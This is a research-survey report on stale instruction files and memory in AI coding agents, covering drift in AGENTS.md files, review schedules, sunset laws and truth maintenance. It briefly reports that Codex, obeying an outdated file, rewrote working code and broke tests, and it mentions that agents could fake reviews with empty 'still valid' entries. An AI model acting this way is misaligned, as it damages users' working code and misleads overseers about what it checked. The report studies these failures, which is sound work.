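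People, agents and other software write these files. About a third of the projects' instructions showed some sign of automatic generation, copied text or AI help when somebody first saved them. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave no mark.

Developers usually record a past decision in the file as a command. A team might write "Use print() for progress messages", which remains an order after the team has switched to something else. Developers also add rules to stop an agent from repeating a mistake. In both cases, they tend to leave out the reason. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions gave none, and only about one project in ten cited an incident or other evidence anywhere. Some rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", hardly need a reason, but a choice like PostgreSQL over Redis does need one.

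These figures cover files that teams publish with their code, not the notes that an agent writes for itself, which could be more or less accurate.

### Accurate maps and broken rules

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code and its history. It looked at two kinds of claim: path claims, which name a file or folder, and dependency rules, which restrict which parts of the program may import (use code from) which others.

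A program looked up every path, and Ghimire checked a sample of the missing ones by hand. For the rules, a Claude model turned each sentence into a form that a program could test against the code. Ghimire reviewed all the converted rules, and a second person checked the main results.

| | Path claims | Dependency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 41,090 | 184 |
| Share that didn't fit the code | About 2.2% at the time of the study | At least 18% on the day somebody wrote them |
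| Typical mismatches | A file that somebody had moved or renamed, a planned folder that nobody built, a path that seems invented | A ban on a library that the team was still removing |

The program failed to find 5.3% of the paths, but more than half of those were examples, placeholders or other text that made no claim about the project. The remaining error rate is similar to the 3.5% that Ghimire and Damian estimate for READMEs, which introduce projects to human readers. Slightly more than half of the truly incorrect paths had been wrong from the start.

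Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, and 2.6% of them went stale. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, usually in the same commit (a saved change to the code) that moved the file. The rest were still uncorrected when the study ended, typically two months after going stale.

Claims that went stale did so after a median of 20 days, and Ghimire and Damian conclude that staleness comes early rather than building up slowly. But they followed the typical claim for only 1.7 months, so most of the stale claims they found would have gone stale early even if the risk were constant over time. The study therefore provides little evidence about files that are two years old.

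An earlier study, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), flagged references to code as outdated in 23.0% of 356 projects. These were only 1.27% of all the references checked, and when one of the researchers inspected 50 of them, 32 were really outdated. The two studies are compatible, even though 23.0% sounds much worse, because a project with dozens of references can easily have one that is outdated.

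By contrast, in 26 of the 33 confirmed cases of a broken dependency rule, all of the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project's rule was "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it". When that rule was written, the project's code imported MUI, a library of interface components, 132 times. The count later fell to 74. The rule describes what the team wants the code to become, so it isn't stale. Ghimire and Damian suggest labelling such rules as goals and listing the current exceptions.

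Both studies measured claims that a program can check inside the project. The code doesn't show whether the operations team runs Redis, so we can't assume that the premises of a decision have the same low error rate as paths.

### Editing a file is not the same as reviewing it

Studies disagree on how often teams update these files. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied private projects at 27 companies and found that teams had never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first saving them. Part of the gap is probably because Zarzycki counted a project's two main files as one unit, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted each file separately and included more specialised ones, such as saved commands. Popular open-source projects may also get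 more attention than company code.

An edit to a file doesn't show that anyone reread the rest of it, and even well-maintained projects leave outdated instructions in place. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* describes how Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library. For 13 days afterwards, one of its files for agents still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and contained an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. For 24 days, Codex's own AGENTS.md contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

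*Codified Context* (2026) reports that on one complex project, outdated specifications led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing. The project now has a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if somebody has changed the code without updating its specification. Such a warning could catch a renamed folder, but not a rise in the queue's load, because that changes no code.

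### Do the files help?

Instruction files have little measurable effect on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. On average, the success rate was 2.4% higher with the developers' files than with none, and 2% lower with AI-generated files. Either difference could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds raised costs by roughly 20% because the agents followed the instructions and explored and tested more.

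*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect of context files on success, in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The failures Khatri examined came from poor design choices and coding errors, which a file of project facts wouldn't have prevented. But with only 17 tasks, the study had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. Khatri estimated that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time.

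Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at code quality instead. After open-source projects started using agents, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may arise because teams that write such files are more careful in general.

None of these comparisons separated accurate files from outdated ones, but Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) did in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They gave agents a project whose code followed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents, and varied the written standard that came with it.

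| What the agent had | Choices that followed the better practice |
|---|---|
| Good code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Good code and no standard | 33% |
| Good code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than keeping it. That conclusion fits their test, because the bad standard was wrong on every choice they scored. But when a real file has one bad line and fifty good ones, correcting the line is better than deleting the file.

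In *Stale Instruction Files*, agents nearly always followed the outdated file when it conflicted with the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

According to *Stale Instruction Files*, this happens because the agent's software presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. As a result, a stale line in the file also takes priority over the code. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code in any conflict, the share of choices that followed the code rose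 from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

In every project they tested, the file was out of date rather than the code. But in the project that was removing MUI, the same instruction to prefer the code would lead an agent to keep adding it. Always preferring the code therefore prevents some errors and causes others, and it would do harm in the case of some of Ghimire and Damian's broken rules.

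### Storing the reason with the change

*Lore*, a proposal from March 2026, puts the reasons in the commit itself instead of a separate file. Every commit in Git, the most widely used version control system, has a message, and Git already supports labelled lines at the end of it. *Lore* defines labels for constraints, rejected alternatives, confidence, instructions to later developers, and what the author did and didn't test. The commit that first added the job queue might have this message:

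> Run background jobs without adding another system
>
> Constraint: Load is under 50 jobs a second
>
> Constraint: Operations team does not run Redis
>
> Rejected: Redis | one more system to run
>
> Not-tested: More than 300 jobs a second

Before changing a file, an agent would run a command that lists the decisions recorded for that file. This avoids one weakness of similarity search, because the agent finds the decision through the code it is about to change, even if the task doesn't mention queues.

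*Lore* argues that a reason stored this way "cannot drift out of sync", since nobody can change the commit and its message separately. This keeps the message matched to the code in that commit. But the load isn't part of the commit and can rise while the message stays the same, so a reader can tell when the reason was recorded but not whether it still holds.

A date still lets an agent see that the load figure is eight months old and list everything that has changed in the code since. *Lore* also includes a command for finding constraints that may be outdated. With only the project's history, such a command could check a constraint's age or later changes to the code, but neither would reveal that the operations team has installed Redis.

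A drawback of permanent messages is that nobody can correct an old one, so a later commit has to supersede it, and the agent has to read both and prefer the newer. Some decisions also have no obvious commit to go in. If the team reviews the queue at 80 jobs a second and decides to keep PostgreSQL, the code doesn't change, so the most recent recorded reason is still the old one.

Nobody has published a test of *Lore*. The proposal outlines a six-month test in which two teams would work on the same project, one with *Lore* and one without. It would measure, among other things, how often agents suggest an approach that the team has already rejected. Fewer repeats would count as success, even though an agent should suggest Redis again once the load has outgrown PostgreSQL.

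### Checking the code against the decision

A model can also compare the code with the recorded decisions and report any conflict. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* tested this on 980 ADRs from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a search found the five most similar pieces of code. A small open model, Marco-o1, then judged whether the code followed the decision, violated it or didn't provide enough information to tell, and three other models assessed its answer.

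Human experts checked a sample of 305 decisions. Marco-o1 was right on 91.1% of them, and the other models on 83% to 90%. Marco-o1 identified every decision that the code followed and 87.6% of those the code didn't follow. When the code didn't show whether a decision had been followed, Marco-o1 recognised this in only 68.8% of cases and gave a definite verdict on the rest.

The researchers examined 92 decisions that at least some of the models had misjudged. The largest group, 42%, concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as how the team sets up its servers. Another 26% were broad principles without a clear test, and 17% depended on how several parts of the system work together. The queue decision resembles the first group in that the choice between PostgreSQL and Redis may appear in server settings rather than in the program.

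The accuracy figure also leaves out some likely errors. The models were told to answer "not compliant" both when the code contradicted the decision and when they found no sign of the decision in the code. Five excerpts from a project with tens of thousands of lines can easily miss the relevant part. The experts worked from the same material as the models, so they probably couldn't catch these errors. The models were small, and current ones would probably make fewer reasoning mistakes, but they would need a better search to avoid these errors.

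Even a perfect check would answer only whether the code matches the record. The researchers filtered out decisions marked as superseded or rejected and treated the others as binding, including any that a team had abandoned without updating the status. For the queue, there are four possibilities:

| | Premises still hold | Premises have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Code still uses PostgreSQL | The check passes, and nothing is wrong. | The check passes, but the decision needs a review. |
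| Somebody has moved the queue to Redis | The check reports a violation, and the code is probably wrong. | The check reports a violation, and the record is probably out of date. |

The check gives the same result across each row, so it doesn't distinguish a bad change from an outdated decision. Both happen in practice. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months, and architects often changed the written model instead of the code. An agent that automatically repaired every violation would sometimes undo a deliberate improvement, much as Codex did when it rewrote working code to match an old file.

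The project's history can help explain why code breaks a recorded rule. If the code is older than the rule, the rule is probably a goal, as with MUI. If the code is newer, someone either overlooked the decision or changed their mind, and the commit message may show which if it includes a reason. The history doesn't help with the top right cell of the table, where the code and the record agree and only the load has changed.

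## Should recorded decisions expire?

A recorded decision should have a date by which someone must review it, but it shouldn't lapse just because it is old. The right date depends on how often the decision's premises change, how much work a review takes and how much harm an outdated decision would do, so it varies widely between decisions. A decision that fails its review is still worth keeping, marked with the period in which it applied.

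Little research on agent memory deals with discarding stored information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, sorted 435 works by the stages of memory each one covers. They counted 269 works on retrieval and 200 on writing, but only 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback, meaning undoing what an agent did because of a bad record. These figures are estimates, not a complete count, but the shortage is probably real because most of the search rounds looked specifically for neglected topics such as deletion and rollback. Systems that do forget mostly let old records fade instead of removing them.

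### Six rules for old records

Each of the common rules suits some cases and handles others badly, as the job queue shows.

| Rule | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Someone asks why the team first chose PostgreSQL | The agent wants the current choice and finds three old ones beside it |
| Let the latest statement win | A developer writes that the queue has moved to Redis | A developer remarks that Redis might be worth a try |
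| Fade with age | The note describes last week's outage | The decision is old, but its premises still hold |
| Delete after a fixed time | The note describes a temporary workaround | The agent needs the decision only twice a year |
| Require review by a date | A premise changes slowly and nobody would announce it | A premise fails the day after a review |
| Keep the record with its period of validity | Someone asks what the team used in February | The load rises, but no message contradicts the note |

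A system can combine several of these options because it can choose what to store separately from what to use in a given answer. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that hides an older value behind a newer one when the question is about the present, and makes the older value available again when the question is about the past. In a comparison of variants, the version with no forgetting scored lowest.

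Replacing older statements with newer ones also requires judging which new statements should count. *Fortunate Recall* keeps "lives in Istanbul" while the user is thinking about moving to London, and replaces it only when the user has moved.

### When old records do more harm than none

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules in cases where a fact reverses without announcement. Their simulated agent has to pick the right tool for each task. One tool works for a while, then the environment starts to accept a different one, and the agent learns only from the results of its attempts.

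During the 40 tasks after the full reversal, an agent that kept everything succeeded 21.0% of the time, averaged over 50 runs, while an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9%. Letting the latest statement override earlier ones did no better than keeping everything, because the agent recorded only successes. It kept trying the old tool, so it never had a success with the new one to record. An agent that always builds on PostgreSQL has the same problem, since it never produces any evidence about Redis.

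Zhou and colleagues' own method, TEPA, succeeded 95.0% of the time. It files each record under a topic and counts how often later results support it (*s*) or conflict with it (*f*). From these it estimates how reliable the record is:

reliability = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

Once a record has at least five results, TEPA withdraws it if this figure falls below 0.3. That test alone would be very slow to drop a trusted record, since one with 20 successes would need 49 failures. A second test therefore looks only at recent results and withdraws the record if fewer than about a third were successes. The withdrawn record goes into an archive, and the agent can bring it back if the old tool starts working again. A success rate of 95.0% means about two failures in 40 tasks, mostly just after the reversal.

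Two failures do little harm in a simulation, but in the queue example they might be two batches of receipts that never reached customers. The cause might also be a network fault rather than the choice of database.

Fixed programs, not a language model, chose the actions in these runs, so the results show what each rule leaves in memory but not how a model would respond to it. In a similar simulation with changing user preferences, keeping every record again did much worse after the reversal than having no memory (13.8% against 83.7%). A version of TEPA that tests new records before using them avoided this harm, reaching 87.2% after the reversal, but over the whole run it was statistically indistinguishable from having no memory.

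TEPA also depends on filing records under the right topic. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the topics, success after the reversal fell to 77.7%. On an outside benchmark that states each new fact outright, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the answers, TEPA scored 89.0%, the same as simply letting the latest statement override earlier ones. On a much longer version, TEPA scored zero, while keeping everything scored 35.0%. Withdrawing old facts doesn't help an agent find the right material in a very long history, and in this case it seems to have made the results worse.

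Zhou and colleagues also work out that keeping every record is worse than keeping none when the chance that an outdated record reaches the agent, multiplied by the chance that the agent follows it, exceeds the benefit of the records that are still valid. Keeping everything can therefore work well for a project whose facts rarely change.

### Letting notes fade

Fading needs no evidence that anything has changed, which makes it easy to apply. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running long-lived agents, stores a confidence score with each fact and halves it every 30 days:

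confidence now = confidence when stored × 2^(−age in days / 30)

It makes this calculation when the agent reads the fact, so the record never changes. After eight months, the PostgreSQL note would have about 1/256 of its original confidence. Its confidence would be the same whether the load was 40 jobs a second or 400.

A score that falls towards zero also overstates the risk for premises that can become true again. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) models facts that switch between true and false. If each day a true premise has a 1% chance of becoming false and a false one has a 3% chance of becoming true again, the probability that the premise is false levels off at 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A load that rises every December and falls every January might behave like this.

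Different kinds of facts can also be given different rates of decay. *Fortunate Recall* gives facts about identity and relationships a half-life of 19 days, and travel plans and other logistics 4 days. No single setting for the influence of age could correctly handle both facts in almost any of its test pairs that combined a fact to preserve with one to suppress. Replacing the categories with generic rules barely changed the share of correct answers, but roughly doubled made-up answers, from 12.0% to 24.2% of all questions.

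Different rates do little to identify outdated facts, though. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), removing them changed accuracy on staleness by at most 1.3 percentage points, although it hurt a separate measure of generalisation. *Fortunate Recall* proves that age isn't enough. Two histories can contain the same notes, with the same ages and the same similarity to the question, even if a later note replaced an earlier one in only one of the histories. A search that uses only age and similarity has to rank the notes the same way in both, so its ranking is wrong for at least one history.

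A memory's category can also be a poor guide to how long it stays valid. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) points out that the same type of information can be lasting for one user and short-lived for another. Similarly, one team might change its database every year and another every decade, so a single half-life for "infrastructure decisions" would not suit both.

### Deleting notes that nobody uses

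GitHub's Copilot Memory stores facts about a project for its coding agents, including architectural decisions, and deletes any that go unused for 28 days. The timer may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses a memory. *NeuSymMS* (2026) switches off short-term facts after 24 hours if the agent has never used them, and makes those used three times long-term.

These limits are a sensible way to clear clutter, but how often an agent uses a note is a poor guide to whether it is true or important. If nobody works on the background jobs for two months, the PostgreSQL decision could expire just before a new session proposes Redis. An outdated note that agents read every day would never reach the limit. GitHub reduces this second problem by having Copilot check each project fact against the code it cites. But that check can't detect a rise in the queue's load, so the timer could restart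 on an outdated note.

A fixed end date is best when the end is known in advance. A note such as "no releases until Friday" can expire on Friday without any review.

### Recording when a fact was true

Zep, a company that makes memory software for agents, keeps old facts and records when each one applied. According to Zep's *Facts*, every fact has four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep stored it, and when Zep marked it as no longer valid. If someone writes on 15 May that Bob started at Acme a week ago, Zep records 8 May as the job's start date.

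The dates are most obviously useful for answering questions about the past, such as where a user lived in February, the example in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). They also help when information arrives out of order. In an example from Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs*, Josh says that he divorced Jane last month, then mentions that he married her in August 2005. If the latest statement always replaced earlier ones, the memory would list him as married. Zep's software instead compares when the events happened and marks the marriage as ended.

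Keeping two sets of dates also makes it possible to judge an old decision fairly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends them for reconstructing what an agent believed at a particular time. If the operations team installed Redis in March but the agent found out only in June, an April decision that assumed Redis was not installed rested on a false premise but was reasonable given what the agent knew.

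Zep's software sets an end date on a stored fact when a model judges that new information contradicts it, or when the text gives an end date. A change that nobody records, such as rising load, triggers neither, so the record would still show the note as valid. Zep warns that the dates "do not establish that the source content or the derived fact is true".

Dates also do nothing unless the system uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval, which fits Murshed's finding that Zep's default search often put replaced facts first. In *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026), labelling when each fact applied didn't improve results in a pilot test with equal storage. In a separate comparison with limited storage, explicitly protecting the old and new versions of a fact raised the share of histories that kept both by 27.1 percentage points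 over compaction alone.

### How often to review a decision

Of the six rules, only a review date makes someone look for unreported changes. The simple model below, developed for this report, gives a rough idea of how far apart reviews should be.

Suppose that a premise has the same small chance *r* of failing each day, and that reviews take place every *T* days. Each review uses resources worth *c* and always gives the right answer. If the premise has failed, the outdated decision causes a loss of *L* a day until the next review, which leads to a corrected decision.

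The reviews themselves cost *c*/*T* a day. The chance that the premise fails between two reviews is about *rT*, provided that *rT* is small. On average, the failure comes halfway through the interval, so the decision stays outdated for *T*/2 days and does *LT*/2 of damage. Multiplying the damage by the chance of failure and dividing by *T* gives an expected loss of *LrT*/2 a day. Altogether:

daily cost ≈ *c*/*T* + *LrT*/2

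A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

best *T* = √(2*c* / (*Lr*))

For the queue, suppose it takes 2 minutes to read the load dashboard, the load has a 1% chance each day of outgrowing PostgreSQL, and late jobs then cost the team 4 minutes a day. With *c* = 2, *L* = 4 and *r* = 0.01, the best interval is 10 days. (Without the approximation, it is 10.3 days.)

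The next table adds the PostgreSQL note's other premise and an unrelated note about which code branch new work should go to. All the numbers are invented.

| Premise | Chance of failing each day | Review (minutes) | Harm per day if outdated (minutes) | Best interval | Daily cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL can handle the load | 1% | 2 | 4 | 10 days | 0.40 |
| Redis would be new to the operations team | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1 | 200 days | 0.02 |
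| New work goes to the "spring" branch | 10% | 2 | 40 | 1 day | 4.00 |

With a separate interval for each of the three premises, the agent loses 4.42 minutes a day. With the best single interval, about 1.7 days, it loses 7.0 minutes a day, almost 60% more. It would look for Redis over a hundred times as often as it needed to and still check the branch too rarely. Even within the PostgreSQL note, the two premises need very different dates, so it makes more sense to attach a date to each premise than to the whole note.

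The estimates can be rough. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of *r* that is four times too high or too low only halves or doubles the interval, which raises the cost by 25%. The wording of the premise also affects how often it needs review. A note that gives the server's real limit of 300 jobs a second needs fewer reviews than one that says 50, because the load is less likely to pass 300.

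The model is least reliable when failures come in bursts. Signing a large customer could make the load premise much more likely to fail that week, and the team should review it then instead of waiting for the date. Wu and colleagues found that rules based on half-lives did badly once changes in their simulated world stopped following the calendar. The harm *L* also depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a shipping address, stored sixty days ago, that calls for three different responses depending on the action and how much harm a mistake would do. A review date set in advance can't reflect this, so important actions may also need a live check.

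### Do scheduled reviews change anything?

The model assumes that every review is genuine. Governments have tested that assumption with sunset clauses, which end a law, programme or agency on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it. According to Baugus and Bose (2015), the date typically comes every four to twelve years in US states, and legislative staff or state auditors usually carry out a review first.

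Most sunset reviews leave the agency in place. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. Together these equal about 16% of the number of reviews. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* gives a similar figure of about 13% for agencies reviewed nationwide from 1976 to 1989.

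But reviews can change an agency without ending it. Since 2001, 80% of the Texas commission's recommendations to lawmakers have become law. Its 2018–19 review of alcohol regulation, where the laws had hardly changed since 1935, cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. That is a real reform, but the sunset process had already existed for about forty years by then. The commission is also reporting on its own work, and some of these changes might have happened anyway.

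Some evidence suggests that reviews become routine. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study by Jones and Quandt (2025) of about 60 years of state data. On average, adopting sunset laws was associated with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is hard to believe for a process that mostly closed minor agencies, and the estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. The timing is more informative, since the gains tended to taper off after about five years. The summary suggests that early reviews cleared a backlog and that agencies then learned how to survive them. It recommends requiring an active vote for every renewal and avoiding automatic extensions.

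An expiry date can work without people learning much from it. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws studied in the Israeli parliament expired, contrary to a common belief that such laws nearly always get renewed. But the findings also cast doubt on whether temporary laws lead to better regulation.

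A note in a project file has no staff or lobby groups to defend it, as an agency does, so agents might review old decisions more honestly. They could also review them more carelessly, because writing "reviewed, still valid" takes almost no effort, and that line would give an old premise a misleadingly recent date. Requiring the reviewer to enter the current load and link to the measurement would make a review harder to fake.

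It also matters what happens if nobody does the review. If the note renews automatically, the date has no effect, and if the system deletes the note, the reason for the decision is lost. Texas lawmakers faced a similar choice in 2025, when they let the state's lottery commission lapse but moved the lottery to another agency. The queue note could change from "accepted" to "needs review" on the due date. Agents could still read why the team chose PostgreSQL, but they would have to check the load before using the note to justify building more on the database.

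## Can a system work out which decisions fall when a premise fails?

A program can work out which decisions lose their support when a premise fails, as long as its memory records both the failure and what each decision depended on. Computer scientists had largely solved the problem of tracing these dependencies by the 1980s. Recording them is harder. The best agent system so far captures nearly all dependencies that users state in the same session as the conclusion that rests on them, but it misses many when the dependency and the conclusion come up in different sessions.

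Review dates don't solve this problem, because a review covers one note at a time. If a review shows that the load has outgrown PostgreSQL, the agent still has to find the later decisions that depend on the queue staying there.

### Storing a justification with each belief

Jon Doyle described a program for this kind of tracing, called a truth maintenance system, in his 1978 MIT master's thesis. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes such a system as an independent module that maintains the beliefs of a larger problem-solving program.

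The larger program does the reasoning and, each time it reaches a conclusion, gives the module a justification listing the statements the conclusion came from. The module marks every statement as "in" or "out", depending on whether it currently has support. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) says a statement is "in" if at least one of its justifications lists only statements that are "in", and if the chain of justifications behind it ends in premises instead of circling back to the statement itself.

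The next table adds two later decisions to the queue example. One of them, the cap on bulk emails, has a second reason unrelated to PostgreSQL.

| Label | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| L | Load is under 50 jobs a second | Premise |
| R | The operations team does not run Redis | Premise |
| M | The email provider limits bulk sending | Premise |
| Q | Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL | L and R together |
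| C | Clean up the queue table every night | Q |
| B | Cap the number of bulk emails | Q, to spare PostgreSQL; or M |

Suppose the load rises and the agent retracts L. Q's only justification depends on L, so Q goes out, and so does C, which depends only on Q. B loses one justification but keeps the other, so it stays in. The agent now has two decisions to reconsider, whereas a search for notes about PostgreSQL might have returned all three.

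A conclusion stands as long as every statement in at least one of its justifications holds. If either low load or the absence of Redis had been a sufficient reason on its own, the agent would have recorded two justifications for Q, and Q would have survived. Most of the affected conclusions in Chae and colleagues' supply-chain simulation survived for similar reasons.

The rule against circular support is useful for agents that learn from their own notes. Suppose one session records that PostgreSQL is the team's standard because the queue uses it, and another session cites that standard as a reason to keep the queue there. Once L fails, the two notes support only each other, so the system marks both as out.

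A justification can also list statements that must be out. For example, the agent could justify Q by L and the lack of any report that operations runs Redis. Q would then stay in until somebody made such a report. The agent doesn't have to confirm that operations doesn't run Redis, but it counts the lack of a report as support, so Q stays in even if the operations team installs Redis without telling the agent.

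The module keeps the justifications of statements that go out, so if the load drops again and L returns, Q and C return too, without anyone having to repeat the argument.

However, the module treats the statements only as labels, so it can't detect that a dashboard reading of 400 jobs a second contradicts L. The agent has to notice the contradiction and retract L. Marking Q "out" means only that Q has lost its recorded support, not that Q is false.

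### Comparing several sets of assumptions

Doyle's module works with one set of beliefs at a time. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) found this too restrictive for his work, which included programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts what a measurement should show, and uses a wrong prediction to narrow down which component has failed. It needs to hold contradictory possibilities at the same time and compare them.

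In de Kleer's system, each statement has a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If L, R and M are the assumptions, the statements Q and C each have the label {L, R}, while the statement B has two sets, {L, R} and {M}. A statement holds whenever all the assumptions in at least one of its sets hold.

| Assumptions that hold | Queue in PostgreSQL (Q) | Nightly clean-up (C) | Email cap (B) |
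|---|---|---|---|
| L, R and M | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R and M (load has risen) | No | No | Yes |
| L and R (provider has dropped its limit) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R only (both have happened) | No | No | No |

An agent could use these labels before anything changes, for instance to find that a rise in load would reopen two decisions. If two dashboards showed conflicting loads, the system could record that the readings can't both be right and still work out what follows from each.

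The drawback is that *n* assumptions allow 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three assumptions and over a billion for thirty. Storing only the smallest sets avoids listing most of them, but de Kleer acknowledges that his system adds overhead when a program needs only one solution. A coding agent usually needs to identify which decisions hold today, so Doyle's simpler method is probably enough for most project notes.

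### Revising beliefs without their history

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published a different theory in 1985, now known by their initials as AGM. It describes how a rational agent should change its beliefs without requiring a record of where they came from. The agent can add a belief, remove one, or revise its beliefs to accept something that contradicts them. Revision combines the other two operations:

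revised beliefs = (old beliefs with "not *a*" removed) + *a*

The main principle is to give up as little as possible, but there may be several equally small ways to do that. Suppose the agent believes that the server can handle 300 jobs a second and that the load is below 300. If the database then becomes overloaded, at least one of these beliefs is probably wrong. AGM has the agent give up whichever ranks lower in "epistemic entrenchment", an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to lose them. (A belief can rank high in this sense for excellent reasons, so the term doesn't imply that it is out of date.)

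The ordering also determines whether a conclusion survives the loss of its premise. Doyle discusses Gärdenfors's example of Oscar, who is wearing a hat on a rainy day. An agent that stops believing it is raining should drop the belief about the hat if rain was Oscar's only reason to wear one, but keep it if Oscar wears a hat in any weather. AGM can represent either case through the ordering. But somebody has to put that information into the ordering, and Doyle argues that keeping the ordering up to date would take about as much work as keeping the reasons.

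The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected in 1986 that people rarely keep track of their justifications. He inferred this from experiments in which people kept beliefs after losing the evidence for them, as the Stanford students did with the firefighters. He also thought it reasonable for people to keep a belief until they have a specific reason to doubt it. Gärdenfors added in 1990 that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that justifications seldom fail anyway.

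Doyle replies that a useful program needn't reason as people do, and that Gärdenfors gave no figures for the computation required. For simple justifications, the time to update a truth maintenance system grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much more slowly. A program can also record reasons without acting on them every time.

Harman's rule works best for beliefs whose support the believer has forgotten. An engineer who can't remember why the team chose PostgreSQL may have years of experience behind that preference. A new agent session has only the note and the model's general knowledge from training. If it keeps every note until somebody objects, it will keep the PostgreSQL note even after an unreported rise in load.

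### Asking a model which old notes to retire

Truth maintenance systems got their justifications from programs that reported each step of their reasoning. Agents mostly have conversations and files, which often leave out what depends on what. CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, works without stored links by using a language model to judge which old memories new evidence affects.

CUPMem files each memory under one of ten areas of a user's life, and then under a narrower heading such as the user's current way of commuting. If a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, the system updates the health entry and uses a model to identify which other areas the injury could affect. It collects old memories from those areas, plus a few from elsewhere as a precaution. A model then decides whether to keep each memory, archive it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.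 "Unknown" suits this user's commute, because the agent can infer that cycling is unlikely but not how the user now gets to work.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem answered 68.0% of STALE's questions correctly, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the chat history directly. When a request assumed the outdated belief, CUPMem was right 75–78% of the time, while the model alone was never right. The researchers shortened the histories to fit GPT-4o-mini's context window by removing only unrelated conversations, which should have made the task easier for the model alone.

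This approach can find dependencies that nobody wrote down, but it relies on good guesses. General knowledge is enough to connect a broken leg with cycling, but it is much less likely to reveal that a team capped its bulk emails to avoid overloading a database. CUPMem's ten areas describe a person's life, so a coding agent would need a different set. If the model misses a connection when the evidence arrives, the old note stays active unless something later prompts a recheck.

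### Following links that are already there

Wang and colleagues describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. It gives each memory one of four states (active, needs verification, historical only or superseded) instead of marking it as in or out. The state affects how high the memory ranks in a search. Active memories rank higher for questions about the present, while historical and superseded ones rank higher for questions about the past.

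When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI marks the old one as superseded and follows its links. It labels any note that the memory supported "needs verification", and anything that used that note "historical only". In the queue example, the PostgreSQL decision would become "needs verification" and the nightly clean-up "historical only". That seems backwards, since the team will still need the clean-up if PostgreSQL passes the check. PACMI also doesn't account for a second justification, so it would demote the email cap even though the provider's limit still supports it.

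Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six old memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of this improvement came from a separate step that checks questions for outdated assumptions. Without that step, accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. When the researchers stopped changes from passing along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574).

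The test was too small to show much benefit from the links. The model could see up to five notes at once, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could usually work out the consequences without the links. In a store with thousands of notes, it would see only a small fraction.

Annotators also supplied the links, and every case had the same chain of two. PACMI marked every affected memory correctly, which shows that the program follows links properly but not that an agent could create them.

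### A failure in one place, its effects in another

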